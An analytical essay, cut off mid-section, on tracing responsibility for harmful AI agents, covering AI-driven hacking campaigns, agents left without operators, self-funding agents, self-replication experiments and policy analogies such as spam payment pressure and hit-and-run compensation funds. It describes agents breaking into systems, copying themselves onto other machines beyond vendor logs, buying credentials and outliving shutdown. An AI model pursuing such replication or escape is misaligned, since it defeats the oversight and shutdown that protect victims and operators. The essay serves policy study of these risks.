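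Google described an exposed server holding more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, Google reported another exposed server, where several AI models were finding software flaws and attacking them, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

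In late November, Amazon published a case that had also begun with an unprotected Cairn panel. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the panel's operator had been attacking universities in East Asia since September. Amazon linked the operator to China but did not name anyone. Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks with Cairn.

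The known cases may therefore make anonymous agents look more traceable than they are. Suppose people launch 100 campaigns and leave a server open in 30 of them. Researchers find 10 of those 30, and they find 2 of the other 70 by other means. They can then read the operator's instructions in 10 of the 12 campaigns they know about, or 83%, but in only 10% of all campaigns. The real proportions are unknown. Operators also read security news and may learn to secure their servers. For example, a password on the control panel would have kept Fagerland out.

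Victims see a different set of cases, because they notice a break-in whether or not the attacker was careless. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reported that the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded by November to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. CISA's statement, as reported, gives neither the number of incidents nor the share traced to a person. Those figures would be much more informative than another exposed panel.

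For now, agents may also expose their operators in ways that human hackers would not. Unit 42 observes that the agent in its case left evidence that wouldn't have existed if the hacker had worked by hand. Agents keep long written records of their reasoning, and current attack tools generate a lot of detectable activity because they favour speed over stealth.

Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks, however, told a briefing that AI would make attackers harder to identify, according to News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026). She also expects more attacks by individuals with a grudge against a former employer or a business that let them down. The dentist's spiteful ex-patient would be one example. Such people have less practice than professional criminals at covering their tracks, but they usually have only one target, so researchers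 have fewer chances to come across them.

Investigators could also know more than they have published. Security companies share findings with one another and with the police, and they may prefer not to publicly name a suspect. A later arrest could still reveal who was responsible in any of these cases.

### What the humans told their agents

The recovered records of these attacks usually contain a human's instructions, though often very short ones, even though headlines tend to stress that no human was involved. Fagerland's hacker described their preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The operator of Operation Snowball sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop", chose which part of the network to attack, and put three machines off limits. Malbear describes someone who delegated the break-in and checked in occasionally.

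Unit 42's researchers recovered one opening task and no further human input from a session in which the agent switched from one kind of target to another. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that his team could read the instructions the hacker was passing to the models. In the universities' case, the attacker supplied a list of addresses and a one-line goal, then intervened in only one session, to direct the agents to a second network.

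Humans sometimes did more of the work than the chat logs show. Palo Alto Networks published another Cairn case in November, in which one person or a small team attacked at least 19 organisations and broke into ten, often after typing little more than a web address and a goal. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), one task included shared passwords and other details of the target, so somebody had gathered intelligence beforehand. The researchers linked the campaign to Chinese intelligence collection with moderate confidence. If they are right, identifying the attackers might not help the victims much, since China would be unlikely to hand over its own spies.

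These instructions mean that the agents had operators, at least when the instructions were sent, so the agents were anonymous rather than orphaned. Symantec's case is less clear. Somebody must have written the captured instructions, but they don't show whether that person was still paying attention.

### The level each trace reached

The table includes the six main cases and the two November cases. It shows what the published reports establish. "No" under "Person made to answer?" means the reports mention no penalty, compensation or arrest.

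| Case | Agent identified? | Account or server found | What is known of the person | Person made to answer? | Human instructions on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Yes, very probably | GitHub account | Came forward anonymously | No, apart from an apology | Quoted by the operator, unverified |
| hackerbot-claw | Probably, partly on its own word | GitHub account | Nothing beyond the account name | No | The account's description of its own method |
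| knaithe / KnYuan | Yes | Server, GitHub project, and an OpenAI account believed to be linked | Two aliases and a probable city | No | An opening task sent by Telegram |
| Agent on hijacked models | Yes, but only its instructions | None reported | Nothing reported | No | Full written instructions |
| 1,200 websites | Yes | Cairn control panel | Chinese speaker | No | Fewer than 100 characters |
| Operation Snowball | Yes | Server with transcripts | Probably of Chinese origin | No | Short messages during the attack |
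| 19 organisations | Yes | Server in Hong Kong | One person or a small team, probably linked to China | No | Mostly a web address and a one-line goal |
| East Asian universities | Yes | Cairn control panel | Linked to China | No | Target list, one-line goal, one later session |

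## What would an agent with nobody behind it look like?

In almost all of those cases, a person wrote the agent's instructions and could presumably have stopped it. Nobody directs an orphaned agent, and nobody who could stop it knows it is running.

An agent could end up with nobody behind it because its owner forgets it, dies or goes out of business. Somebody could also build an agent that nobody can control, or an agent could copy itself to a machine its owner doesn't know about. An owner could forget even a simple agent, but an agent would have to be very capable to survive on its own or spread.

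### How an agent could lose its operator

Suppose one of the dentist's patients sets up an agent to chase a refund on a crown. He pays $500 in advance for a server and model use, gets his refund, and forgets about the agent. He never told it when to stop, so it keeps writing to the practice, and then starts asking other patients whether they were overcharged too. He could stop it in a minute if he knew it was still running. The agent is orphaned until somebody reminds him. The dentist may well do that if the emails mention the crown, so many orphans of this kind would be temporary.

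When an agent's owner dies, it is harder to get someone else to take responsibility for it, because his relatives may not know it exists. Similarly, whoever winds up a bankrupt company may sell its assets and close its bank account without learning that a former employee left an agent running on a rented server.

An agent with nobody behind it need not start out harmful. Leibo and colleagues imagine people coming to trust an agent to settle a certain kind of dispute, and still using it after its owner has died. It might work well for years and then do harm because it or the world has changed. They doubt that a law requiring every agent to have an owner or guardian would be enough, since owners die and guardians disappear.

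Other people might create an orphan on purpose. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs, moves between hosting companies, adjusts its own methods and needs no further human involvement. The paper calls releasing an agent this way "launch-and-detach". Some builders might do it for money. Others might do it as an experiment, which is how the paper describes the early days of Bitcoin. The builder may know that the agent is running, but it is still an orphan if neither the builder nor anyone else can direct or stop it.

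An agent that copies itself could leave behind copies that nobody oversees, even if its owner is attentive. The owner might learn what the agent is doing, switch it off, and reasonably believe the problem is over while a copy keeps running on a stranger's computer. Qu and colleagues expect that after several generations of copying and self-modification, harms would become increasingly difficult to trace to a particular human author.

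### Agents that hold their own money

People have already tried to build agents with their own funds, mostly using cryptocurrency. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and no bank has to check who that is. Qu and colleagues give two early examples. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that managed a social media account and a wallet, and Spore.fun is a project in which agents reproduce and compete with one another.

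Qu and colleagues classify such projects as only partly self-sovereign. Most of the agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins" (cryptocurrencies based on a joke), so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them. The paper describes Truth Terminal as built by its developers to generate revenue, but does not establish who held the keys to the agent's wallet. A wallet in an agent's name is weak evidence that the agent controls it, because a person who sets one up can keep a copy of the key.

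The server matters at least as much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", where a system acts on its own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", where, roughly, nobody can simply stop it from running. Many agents have considerable intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, since an administrator can shut down the server. A wallet provides neither. It lets the agent pay without a human approving each payment, which ordinary financial services also allow. So unless there is evidence to the contrary, whoever ran a "self-owning" agent's server kept control of it.

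The way an agent shares its income also affects who is behind it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- All the copies of an agent use one wallet, which the developer set up. The developer profits and can hinder the copies by withdrawing the money.
- Each copy has a private wallet for its own costs and passes part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer.
- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything.

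They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first, which seems right. Early agents of this kind would then have a person behind them, or at least someone collecting the money. With private wallets, that person might profit without being able to stop the agent. Such an agent could be an orphan in the strict sense, though a court is unlikely to have much sympathy for a developer who takes the proceeds and says he can't control the agent. Qu and colleagues would keep people liable if they materially helped to deploy an agent or benefit from it.

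They also argue that developers have a commercial reason to make agents fully self-sovereign, because an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform can survive an account suspension. This is a good reason to make an agent hard for a platform to stop, but not much of a reason for developers to give up their own off switch. I expect most developers who want to make money to keep one.

### What the agent would have to keep

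An agent without an operator needs computing power, access to a model, money and working credentials. The agent stops if it loses any of these and can't replace what it lost.

An agent usually gets its computing power from a rented server. Qu and colleagues point out that even an agent with plenty of money stops if the hosting company shuts down the only machine it runs on. To survive that, it would need to have already copied itself, its keys and its records elsewhere.

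The agent can keep paying a vendor for a model or run a free one on its own server. Some services that pass requests on to models accept cryptocurrency, so an agent might manage without a bank account. Leibo and colleagues propose that the companies behind the models check each agent's credentials and refuse those under sanction. That could work well against an agent that calls a vendor's model, but it wouldn't stop one that runs a downloaded copy.

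An agent with nobody behind it would still need credentials, which are easy to overlook. Passwords expire, and a website may send a security code to the phone of someone who has died. Opening a new account can require an identity document, which an agent doesn't have, so it might pay a person to open one. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for physical tasks. If an agent did this, an investigator could trace the account to a real, named person who had never directed the agent and might not know what the account was for.

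The money can be worked out. If the forgotten refund agent costs $5 a day to run and has a balance of $500, it lasts 100 days. If it also earns something, it lasts for

balance / (daily cost − daily income).

An agent with $500 and running costs of $5 a day would last 250 days if it earned $3 a day, and 1,000 days if it earned $4.50 a day. It would keep running indefinitely only if its income covered its costs.

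Qu and colleagues state the same condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>,

where E[*R*] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts.

Covering costs on average may not be enough if the income is irregular. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each day of landing a job that pays $500. Its expected income is $5 a day, the same as its costs. But there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it finds no work in its first 100 days and runs out of money on day 100. An agent with no one to lend it money therefore needs a reserve or a comfortable surplus.

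Whether agents can earn this much is uncertain. Qu and colleagues cite a model that its maker says costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, $5 a day buys five hours of running time, and running the model nonstop would use up $500 in about three weeks. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is nearly $29 a day, slightly more than the $24 it would cost to run the dollar-an-hour model around the clock, but the figure comes from one person's account of a single good week.

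Against this, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, on which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since. Qu and colleagues also say that an orphan could get by without broad freelancing skills if it stuck to one narrow line of work or ran only from time to time.

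They worry that the agent's work might be illegal. If an agent adopts whatever methods make money, and spam or fraud pays better than honest work, it may start using them even though its builder never intended this. Training a model to respect the law should make this less likely, but they don't think it would rule it out. The refund agent has no income to protect, so it is more likely to be a nuisance for 100 days and then stop. A mundane problem, such as an expired card, may well stop it sooner.

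### Could an agent copy itself out of reach?

The copying route depends on what agents can do, and the evidence on this has changed quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the skills an agent would need to replicate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%.

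AISI nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests simplify the real tasks, and an agent outside the laboratory would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing. The best models were good at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and stay there. Each added step also lowers the chance of overall success. For example, if an agent had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

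AISI designed RepliBench to provide evidence of what models can't do. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still be unable to. When AISI introduced the benchmark, it judged that the five models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication. They could start up rented servers and write programs that spread, but had trouble with the identity checks that financial services require.

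In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, a security research group, reported agents that completed the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had agents break into another computer, install a model there and start a working copy of themselves. The copy could then do the same to the next computer. Success rates varied widely:

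| Model running the attack | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The Qwen models are free to download, so a Qwen agent could copy its own weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Claude and GPT models run on their vendors' servers and have no access to their own weights. The researchers therefore had the Claude and GPT agents install Qwen instead, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

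The 81% is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 could install a different, weaker model. Qwen would have to do any further copying, presumably at something like its own success rate, so a long chain of copies is less likely than the 81% suggests. But the switch to Qwen also makes tracing harder. If the owner or the vendor shut down the original agent, the copies would keep running on strangers' machines, with no vendor account to close and no vendor log to search. In one run, a chain of Qwen copies passed through Canada, the United States, Finland and India, so an investigator would have needed help from four countries.

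The tests were much easier than the real world. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack, though not what their vulnerabilities were. Outside the tests, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines powerful enough to run a model. Palisade also published a simulation in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but it assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call it an upper limit.

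Household devices are one possible target, because they are numerous and often badly protected. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports experiments that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, could carry out many of the steps needed to spread between devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, but struggled to complete the whole sequence. A more capable model, GLM-5.2, completed it in simplified tests with some of the security removed.

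Anthropic estimated that small models would manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. The estimate extrapolates from laboratory tests, and the end of 2026 is only weeks away. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, the company stressed that it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous rogue system spreading across real household devices.

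Anthropic also expected such agents to spread slowly, perhaps taking days to double in number. In Palisade's simulation, by contrast, going from one copy to 13,000 took between 13 and 14 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. If the number doubled every two days instead, reaching 13,000 would take nearly four weeks, and defenders could do a lot in that time if they noticed the spread.

Copies also have to appear faster than people remove them, which Qu and colleagues treat as the condition for an agent to persist through copying. Even then, a small population can die out by chance. Suppose each copy starts new ones at an average rate of 0.3 a week, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 0.2 a week. In the simplest model, where the rates are constant and the copies are independent, a single copy's line has a 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%, chance of eventually dying out. With ten copies, the chance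 that every line dies out is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. Defenders are therefore much more likely to eliminate the agent if they act early, while it has few copies.

Real copies may not be independent. If they all call one vendor's model through one account, the vendor can stop them all at once. If they all rely on the same flaw in a television box, one software update could remove many of them, as long as owners install it.

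### Signs of a hidden operator

An orphan agent differs from an anonymous one mostly in records that the dentist can't see but a vendor, a hosting company or the police might.

| What to look at | Suggests a hidden operator | Suggests an orphan |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | New orders arrive, or the goal changes for no reason visible in the agent's own work | The last human message is old, and the goal stays the same |
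| Payment | Somebody adds money or replaces an expired card | The balance only falls, or the agent's own earnings cover the bills |
| Gain | Somebody spends the money or uses the stolen data | The proceeds pile up untouched |
| Shutdown | Somebody logs in, complains or starts the agent again elsewhere | Nobody reacts |

Each of these signs can mislead. Some agents, including MJ Rathbun, can edit their own instructions. A change in them is therefore good evidence that a person is behind the agent only if the records show that the change came from outside, for example through a login or a message.

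Automatic payments can continue after the customer's death, until the card expires or the bank closes the account. They show whose card it is but not whether anyone is still watching the agent. A manual top-up is much better evidence that someone is, though that person may be paying a bill without knowing what it is for, as an accounts department might do for years.

Payments are hardest to interpret when the agent sends them automatically. The developer who receives a share of the surplus may have died too, and then the payments would continue without anyone gaining. Investigators would want to know whether anyone has moved the money since it arrived. If the motive is spite, as it may be in the dentist's case, there may be no money, and the only gain is somebody's satisfaction.

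Suspending the agent's server is probably the most useful test of whether anyone is behind it, because this also stops the harm for a while. An owner who was relying on the agent may write to ask what happened, which gives the hosting company someone to talk to. But a careful criminal would abandon the server, so a lack of response doesn't rule out an operator. If the agent can copy itself, it could also reappear on another server with no human involved, so its return would not prove that it had an operator. Investigators would have to find out who or what rented the new server.

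### Why silence proves little

Suppose the police find the model vendor behind the dentist's emails, and the vendor's log shows that nobody has given the agent an instruction for two weeks. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that nobody is behind the agent. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, shows why.

The calculation needs a starting probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 harmful agents with no known operator is an orphan and that the other 999 have operators in hiding. Suppose also that two weeks' silence occurs in 90% of orphans and 30% of anonymous agents. The figure for orphans is below 100% because something other than an order, such as a stranger's message or the agent's own edit, may look like one in the log. The probability that a silent agent is an orphan is

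(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.3) ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%.

Among 10,000 such agents, 10 would be orphans and 9,990 would have hidden operators. Nine of the orphans and 2,997 of the others would be silent, so an agent picked at random from these 3,006 silent ones would have about a 1 in 334 chance of being an orphan.

Silence is three times as common among orphans as among anonymous agents, so it roughly triples the probability that an agent is an orphan, but that probability is still very small. Another two silent weeks would not triple it again, because a person who has ignored an agent for a fortnight will quite likely ignore it for another. The people behind the known hacking campaigns often gave their agents one short goal and then very few further orders, so we should expect quiet logs from many of those agents too.

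The result depends heavily on the starting proportion of orphans, which nobody has measured. Silence would raise a starting probability of 1% to about 3%, and one of 10% to 25%. The proportion may well grow as more people set up agents and forget about them. It probably also varies with the type of harm, since a forgotten agent is a more plausible explanation for 400 polite refund requests than for a campaign to ruin a dentist.

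Better evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Suppose the hosting company's records show that the account holder died before the emails began, that nobody has logged in since, and that the bills are paid from a prepaid balance. Suppose also that such records exist for half of all orphans but for only one in 10,000 anonymous agents, in cases where an impostor has taken over a dead person's account and hidden the takeover. The records are then 5,000 times as common among orphans, and finding them raises the probability from 0.1% to about 83%. They are strong evidence, even though half of all orphans lack them, because an agent with a live operator would hardly ever have them.

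An operator may also simply turn up later, as MJ Rathbun's did about six days after the attack on the volunteer programmer.

### Has anyone confirmed a harmful orphan?

There appears to be no confirmed case of a harmful orphaned agent as of early December 2026. The closest to a direct statement on this is in Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026). He notes that agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of the limits set for them, though he classes full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". The AISI report, which covers models up to 2025, takes a similar view of self-replication. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes it as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate themselves spontaneously.

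These statements are mainly about agents that escape or spread, and it would be surprising if a large population of those had gone unnoticed. We can infer much less from them about agents that somebody forgot. A forgotten agent might do minor harm for a few weeks and stop when the money ran out. The victim would probably take it for spam, and the owner, if he ever found out, would have little reason to publicise it. Many such agents may already have existed, and nobody would have had a reason to look for them. Old computer worms have spread for years with nobody directing them, although they follow fixed instructions, unlike AI agents.

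## How do other technologies fare when the culprit cannot be found?

People who cause harm with older technologies often get away with it, so an attribution rate for AI agents means little without a comparison. Some of these older harms are reasonably well controlled even though the police seldom find the culprit.

### How many culprits are caught

The best figures are for drivers who flee after a fatal crash. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026), which covers the United States from 2017 to 2023, has data on 47% of the drivers who fled and describes them as those who were eventually caught. It has no data on the other 53%, in many cases probably because the police never found them. Attribution here means identifying a person by name. The 47% figure doesn't show how many of the drivers went to court or how long the police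 took to find them.

Police recorded about 919,000 hit-and-run crashes in 2023. These crashes killed 2,872 people, so well under 1% were fatal. Police give far more attention to deaths than to crashes that only damage property, so the share of drivers caught is probably much lower in nonfatal crashes.

A number plate, like an account, leads first to whoever registered it. Only 43.5% of caught drivers owned the vehicle. Most of the others were driving another private person's vehicle, presumably often a relative's or friend's, and fewer than 2% were driving a stolen one. When the driver wasn't the owner, the police could therefore usually ask the owner to name the borrower. The owner of a stolen API key usually can't name the person who used it.

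The share is far lower for cybercrime. The American think tank Third Way, in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), estimated that about three in 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI's internet crime centre led to an arrest. The figure is rough because it compares total arrests with total complaints and doesn't follow each complaint to its outcome. One arrested person may also be behind thousands of complaints. Arrest figures can miss hackers who have been identified, since investigators can know a hacker's name but have no way of reaching him.

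Illegal robocalls, automated calls that often show a false number, are usually traceable at least part of the way. The phone company that delivered the call can look up which company passed it on, and each earlier company can do the same, back to the firm that let the call into the network. That firm can cut off the customer, even one who gave a false name. American regulators publish counts of complaints and fines, but these don't give the share of callers identified. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. Each fine had a named target, so these cases failed at the last step, holding someone responsible for the harm.

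| Harm (United States) | What was counted | Out of | Level of attribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal hit-and-run crashes, 2017–2023 | Drivers with data on record | All drivers who fled | Named person | 47% |
| Reported cybercrime | Arrests | Complaints to the FBI | Person arrested | About 0.3% |
| Illegal robocalls, 2015–2019 | Dollars collected | Dollars of fines imposed | Party made to pay | About 0.003% |

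These figures aren't comparable with the 90.6% of incidents in the AI Incident Database that have a named developer or deployer, because most of those companies never tried to hide. The right comparison depends on the harm. If police arrested the operators behind 5% of reported hacking attacks by agents, that rate would be very poor compared with fatal hit-and-runs but very good for cybercrime.

### Following the money behind spam

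Spammers are hard to find because they mostly send their emails through other people's hijacked computers. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which of the services that spam businesses rely on would be hardest to replace, instead of focusing on the senders.

One example is an email advertising Viagra that a network of hijacked computers called Grum sent in October 2010. The link led to a Russian web address, which a directory server in China translated, and a machine in Brazil served the shop's pages. The payment page was in Turkey. The customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India. The spammer was probably working on commission for the shop and needn't have known anyone at the bank or the supplier.

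Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 to see how many shops shared each of these services. The links came from anti-spam companies, other partners, and hijacking software that the researchers ran in their laboratory. Their programs visited sites covering 98% of the links and grouped pages that looked alike. The researchers kept only the shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software, and found that 45 sales organisations were behind them.

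The researchers then tried to place 120 orders for spam-advertised goods, using a new prepaid Visa card for each one, and 76 were authorised. The card issuer could see which bank had requested each payment. Only 13 banks appeared in the records, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

Other services were concentrated too. A single Russian firm had registered almost 40% of the web addresses. But a spammer who lost an address could buy another for as little as a dollar, and could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. A new merchant account, by contrast, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted such customers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many sellers had changed banks by the end, but nearly all had moved to others on the same short list, and only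 one new bank appeared.

The 95% figure is partly an inference. Levchenko and colleagues could not buy from every site, so they assumed that all the sites of one sales organisation used the same bank. Their purchases supported this with only two exceptions. The figure is also weighted by the amount of spam and covers payments for only three kinds of goods. It leaves out gambling and pornography, which were also popular, and spam sent to spread viruses or steal passwords.

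### Pressure on the banks

In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, set stricter conditions for banks that took them on, and raised its fines. Brand owners began making their own test purchases and reporting fakes to the relevant card company, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face a fine.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organisations over two years and knew which merchant accounts had drawn complaints. All but a handful of these accounts were out of use within 30 days of the complaint. The researchers then checked what happened to their next order from the same seller, and did the same for accounts that fell out of use without a complaint.

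| Next order from the same seller | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

The complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but it is less clear from these numbers whether they put sellers out of business. Medicine sellers were slightly less likely to stop selling after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but that rate is based on only 16 accounts, six of which stopped. Brand owners also chose which sellers to complain about, so those sellers may have differed from the others from the start.

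The better evidence that software sellers gave up comes from the sellers. In November 2011, one seller told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and asked them to stop sending customers. A participant in a Russian-language forum later wrote that all the pirated-software programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues think this campaign succeeded because it covered every such program and targeted each new account as it opened.

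A little arithmetic shows why persistence matters. Suppose an account lasts *d* days before someone closes it, and a replacement takes *r* days. If the seller has only one account at a time, it can take payments for

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

of the time. With an account that lasts 30 days and takes 10 to replace, that is 75%. If the brand owner complains sooner and the account lasts only a week, it falls to 41%. A web address that survives for a day and takes five minutes to replace leaves the seller in business over 99% of the time. Closing an account can also cost the seller money directly, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky customer's income for three to six months and may keep it if there is trouble. McCoy and colleagues say that many sellers stood to lose over $1 million this way.

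Sellers adapted. One kept accounts at four banks, so losing one account did not interrupt its business. Others disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. In 2010, close to 90% of the medicine purchases carried the correct label, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one. Two software sellers dropped the products of the brand that complained and kept selling pirated copies of other brands' products.

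Some pharmacies demanded a photo ID or phoned new customers to catch investigators, which also put off real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Investigators were still making test purchases years later, when McCoy (2016) described payment processors that shared blacklists to screen them out.

Pressure on banks made spam less profitable without anyone learning who sent it. The same approach would work on a harmful agent if the agent needed a service that few firms provide, if replacing that service took longer than finding it and shutting it down, and if investigators could identify the provider from outside. The marked text that Chocron and colleagues propose could replace the test purchase, since it can link an agent's behaviour to a vendor's account.

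The dentist's case meets few of these conditions. A new mail account takes minutes to open, so closing the old one is like taking away a spammer's web address. The agent doesn't ask patients for money, so there is no payment to block. Its account with a model vendor is a better target, particularly if the vendor checks new customers' identities, but not if the operator has a stolen key or runs a free model.

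Criminals' use of cryptocurrency has also changed since the spam studies. In 2012, sellers who tried Bitcoin had little success because ordinary shoppers wouldn't use it. Ransomware gangs have since collected large sums in cryptocurrency from victims who badly want their files back. An agent that buys its own computing power only has to persuade a hosting company to accept cryptocurrency, so it doesn't depend on shoppers' willingness to use it.

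### A worm that outlasted its authors

Spam stops when its owner no longer makes money from it, but the Conficker worm carried on without an owner. The worm, a program that copied itself between Windows computers from November 2008, infected millions of machines. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of whoever wrote it, and no court is publicly known to have convicted anyone of doing so.

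Each day the worm generated a new list of web addresses, 250 at first, which infected machines checked for instructions. Anyone who could work out the list could register the addresses before the worm's creators did. A group of companies, researchers and internet registries did this, and the creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group then had to persuade registries in over a hundred countries and territories to block them. The creators could still reach some machines through direct connections between infected computers, and in April 2009 they used these connections to install other malicious software. After that, there was little sign of anyone sending instructions.

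The defenders had largely cut the operator off, but this didn't remove the worm. It kept spreading to machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch Microsoft had released before the worm appeared. A decade later, hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it. Their owners could have removed it, but most of them probably didn't know it was there.

The Conficker worm became much less dangerous once it was cut off from its authors. It could still copy itself, but without new orders it couldn't do much else with the machines it had infected. Cutting off an AI agent would have the same effect only if the agent depended on its operator for new plans. An agent that can choose its own next step might do as much harm after being cut off as before, or more, because its operator could no longer stop it.

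Cleaning up would also be harder if the agent looked for new flaws, because one software update wouldn't fix them all. However, Conficker needed hardly any computing power and could go unnoticed on an old office computer for years. An agent running its own model needs much more, so the machine's owner is more likely to notice it.

### Orphaned radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories use sealed capsules of radioactive material, and these sometimes go missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls a capsule an orphan source if it is outside regulatory control, either because it was never under such control or because it was abandoned, lost, misplaced, stolen or improperly transferred. A capsule can therefore be an orphan source even if its owner is known.

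In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a radiotherapy machine from a disused clinic and broke open the capsule. People passed around the glowing blue powder inside, and four of them died. The institute that had run the clinic was known, and it had moved to new premises and left the machine behind without telling the regulator. Identifying the institute did not protect the people handling the powder, who needed someone to recognise it and take it away.

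The agency's approach therefore starts before a source is lost. Under its code of conduct, countries should keep a register of the most dangerous radioactive sources, license whoever holds them, and arrange to find and secure any that slip out of control. Border posts and scrapyards use radiation detectors, which pick up a source regardless of who owns it. In the European Union, governments must also arrange funding in advance for recovering orphan sources, so that the work can start before anyone finds the owner.

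Radioactive sources are easier to manage than AI agents because detectors can find them, they can't copy themselves, and they weaken over time. Relatively few firms make the dangerous ones, so a register of them is practical. A register of AI agents would miss any agent that a person sets up at home with free software, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

Hosting companies are in the best position to fill the scrapyard's role. They can check their records for a program that has run for months on a dead customer's prepaid account. For this to work, they would need a duty to check, a safe way to suspend a program that might matter to someone, and a public body to call. None of this would help with copies on hijacked computers, where the company providing the machine doesn't know an agent is running on it.

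### Paying victims of untraced drivers

A person injured by a hit-and-run driver can often get compensation even if the police never find the driver. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays these claims from a levy on motor insurers, which motorists fund through their premiums. EU law requires every member state to have a body that pays such claims. In the United States, victims rely more on their own insurance, which may cover them against unidentified drivers.

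These funds don't pay for everything. EU law lets countries refuse claims for property damage when the vehicle is unidentified, unless the crash also caused serious injury. Many American policies have required proof that the other vehicle touched the victim or the victim's car. Such rules exist because a driver who hits a tree could otherwise blame a nonexistent car.

A fund for victims of untraced agents would have more trouble ruling out false claims than a fund for victims of untraced drivers. A broken leg and a witness are good evidence of a crash. A dentist who says an agent's emails drove away her patients can show the emails, but can't easily prove that an agent wrote them. She could also have set up the agent herself, or exaggerated how many patients she lost. A fund could begin with harms that are easy to verify and measure, such as the cost of restoring deleted files, and investigate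 larger claims more closely.

The fund would also need contributors. Compulsory insurance works for cars because the state registers them and the police can stop uninsured drivers. Model vendors and hosting companies could pay a levy on their sales, which their customers would end up paying. People who run free models on their own machines would contribute nothing, as uninsured drivers do now, but the fund could still work if enough of the market paid.

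Compensation does not stop the harm. This is not a problem for hit-and-run funds, because a crash is over in seconds, but an agent may keep causing harm for months. A fund that paid a dentist harmed by an agent's emails would have to pay her again unless someone also stopped the emails.

### The EU's fallback defendants

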